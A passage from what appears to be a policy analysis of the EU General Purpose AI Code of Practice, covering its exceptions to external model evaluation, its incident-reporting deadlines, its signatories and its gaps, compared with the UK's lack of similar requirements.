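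The exception for similar models saves companies from repeating the same test after every small update, though its effect depends heavily on how strictly the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, judges similarity. The exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one is more worrying. Few firms can test for the worst risks, so developers may have the best excuse for skipping outside evaluation where it matters most. Governments can narrow this exception in practice by helping more firms become qualified, which is a reason to treat assurance policy and frontier safety as parts of the same problem.

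BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must also give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing the model in the EU. They must report a serious cyber security breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. A public authority can then compare these reports with the developer's promises. The UK does not require frontier developers to submit such reports.

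In December 2026 the code is still voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must meet their duties under the AI Act some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool to help industry comply with the Act, and the code's drafters, in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, called it one way of complying. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could enforce these duties with fines from August 2026. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

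The EU code leaves some of the six questions unanswered. Developers still choose their evaluators, so the worry that they will pick a friendly one applies in the EU as much as in the UK. Ordinary hiring bias is not among the four named risks, and reports to the AI Office aren't automatically made public. But a developer that signs the code needs a recognised reason to go without an outside evaluator, whereas in Britain it can decline without one. British firms could do the evaluations, since the code gives developers a reason to hire them, but the UK government would have no right to see the findings.
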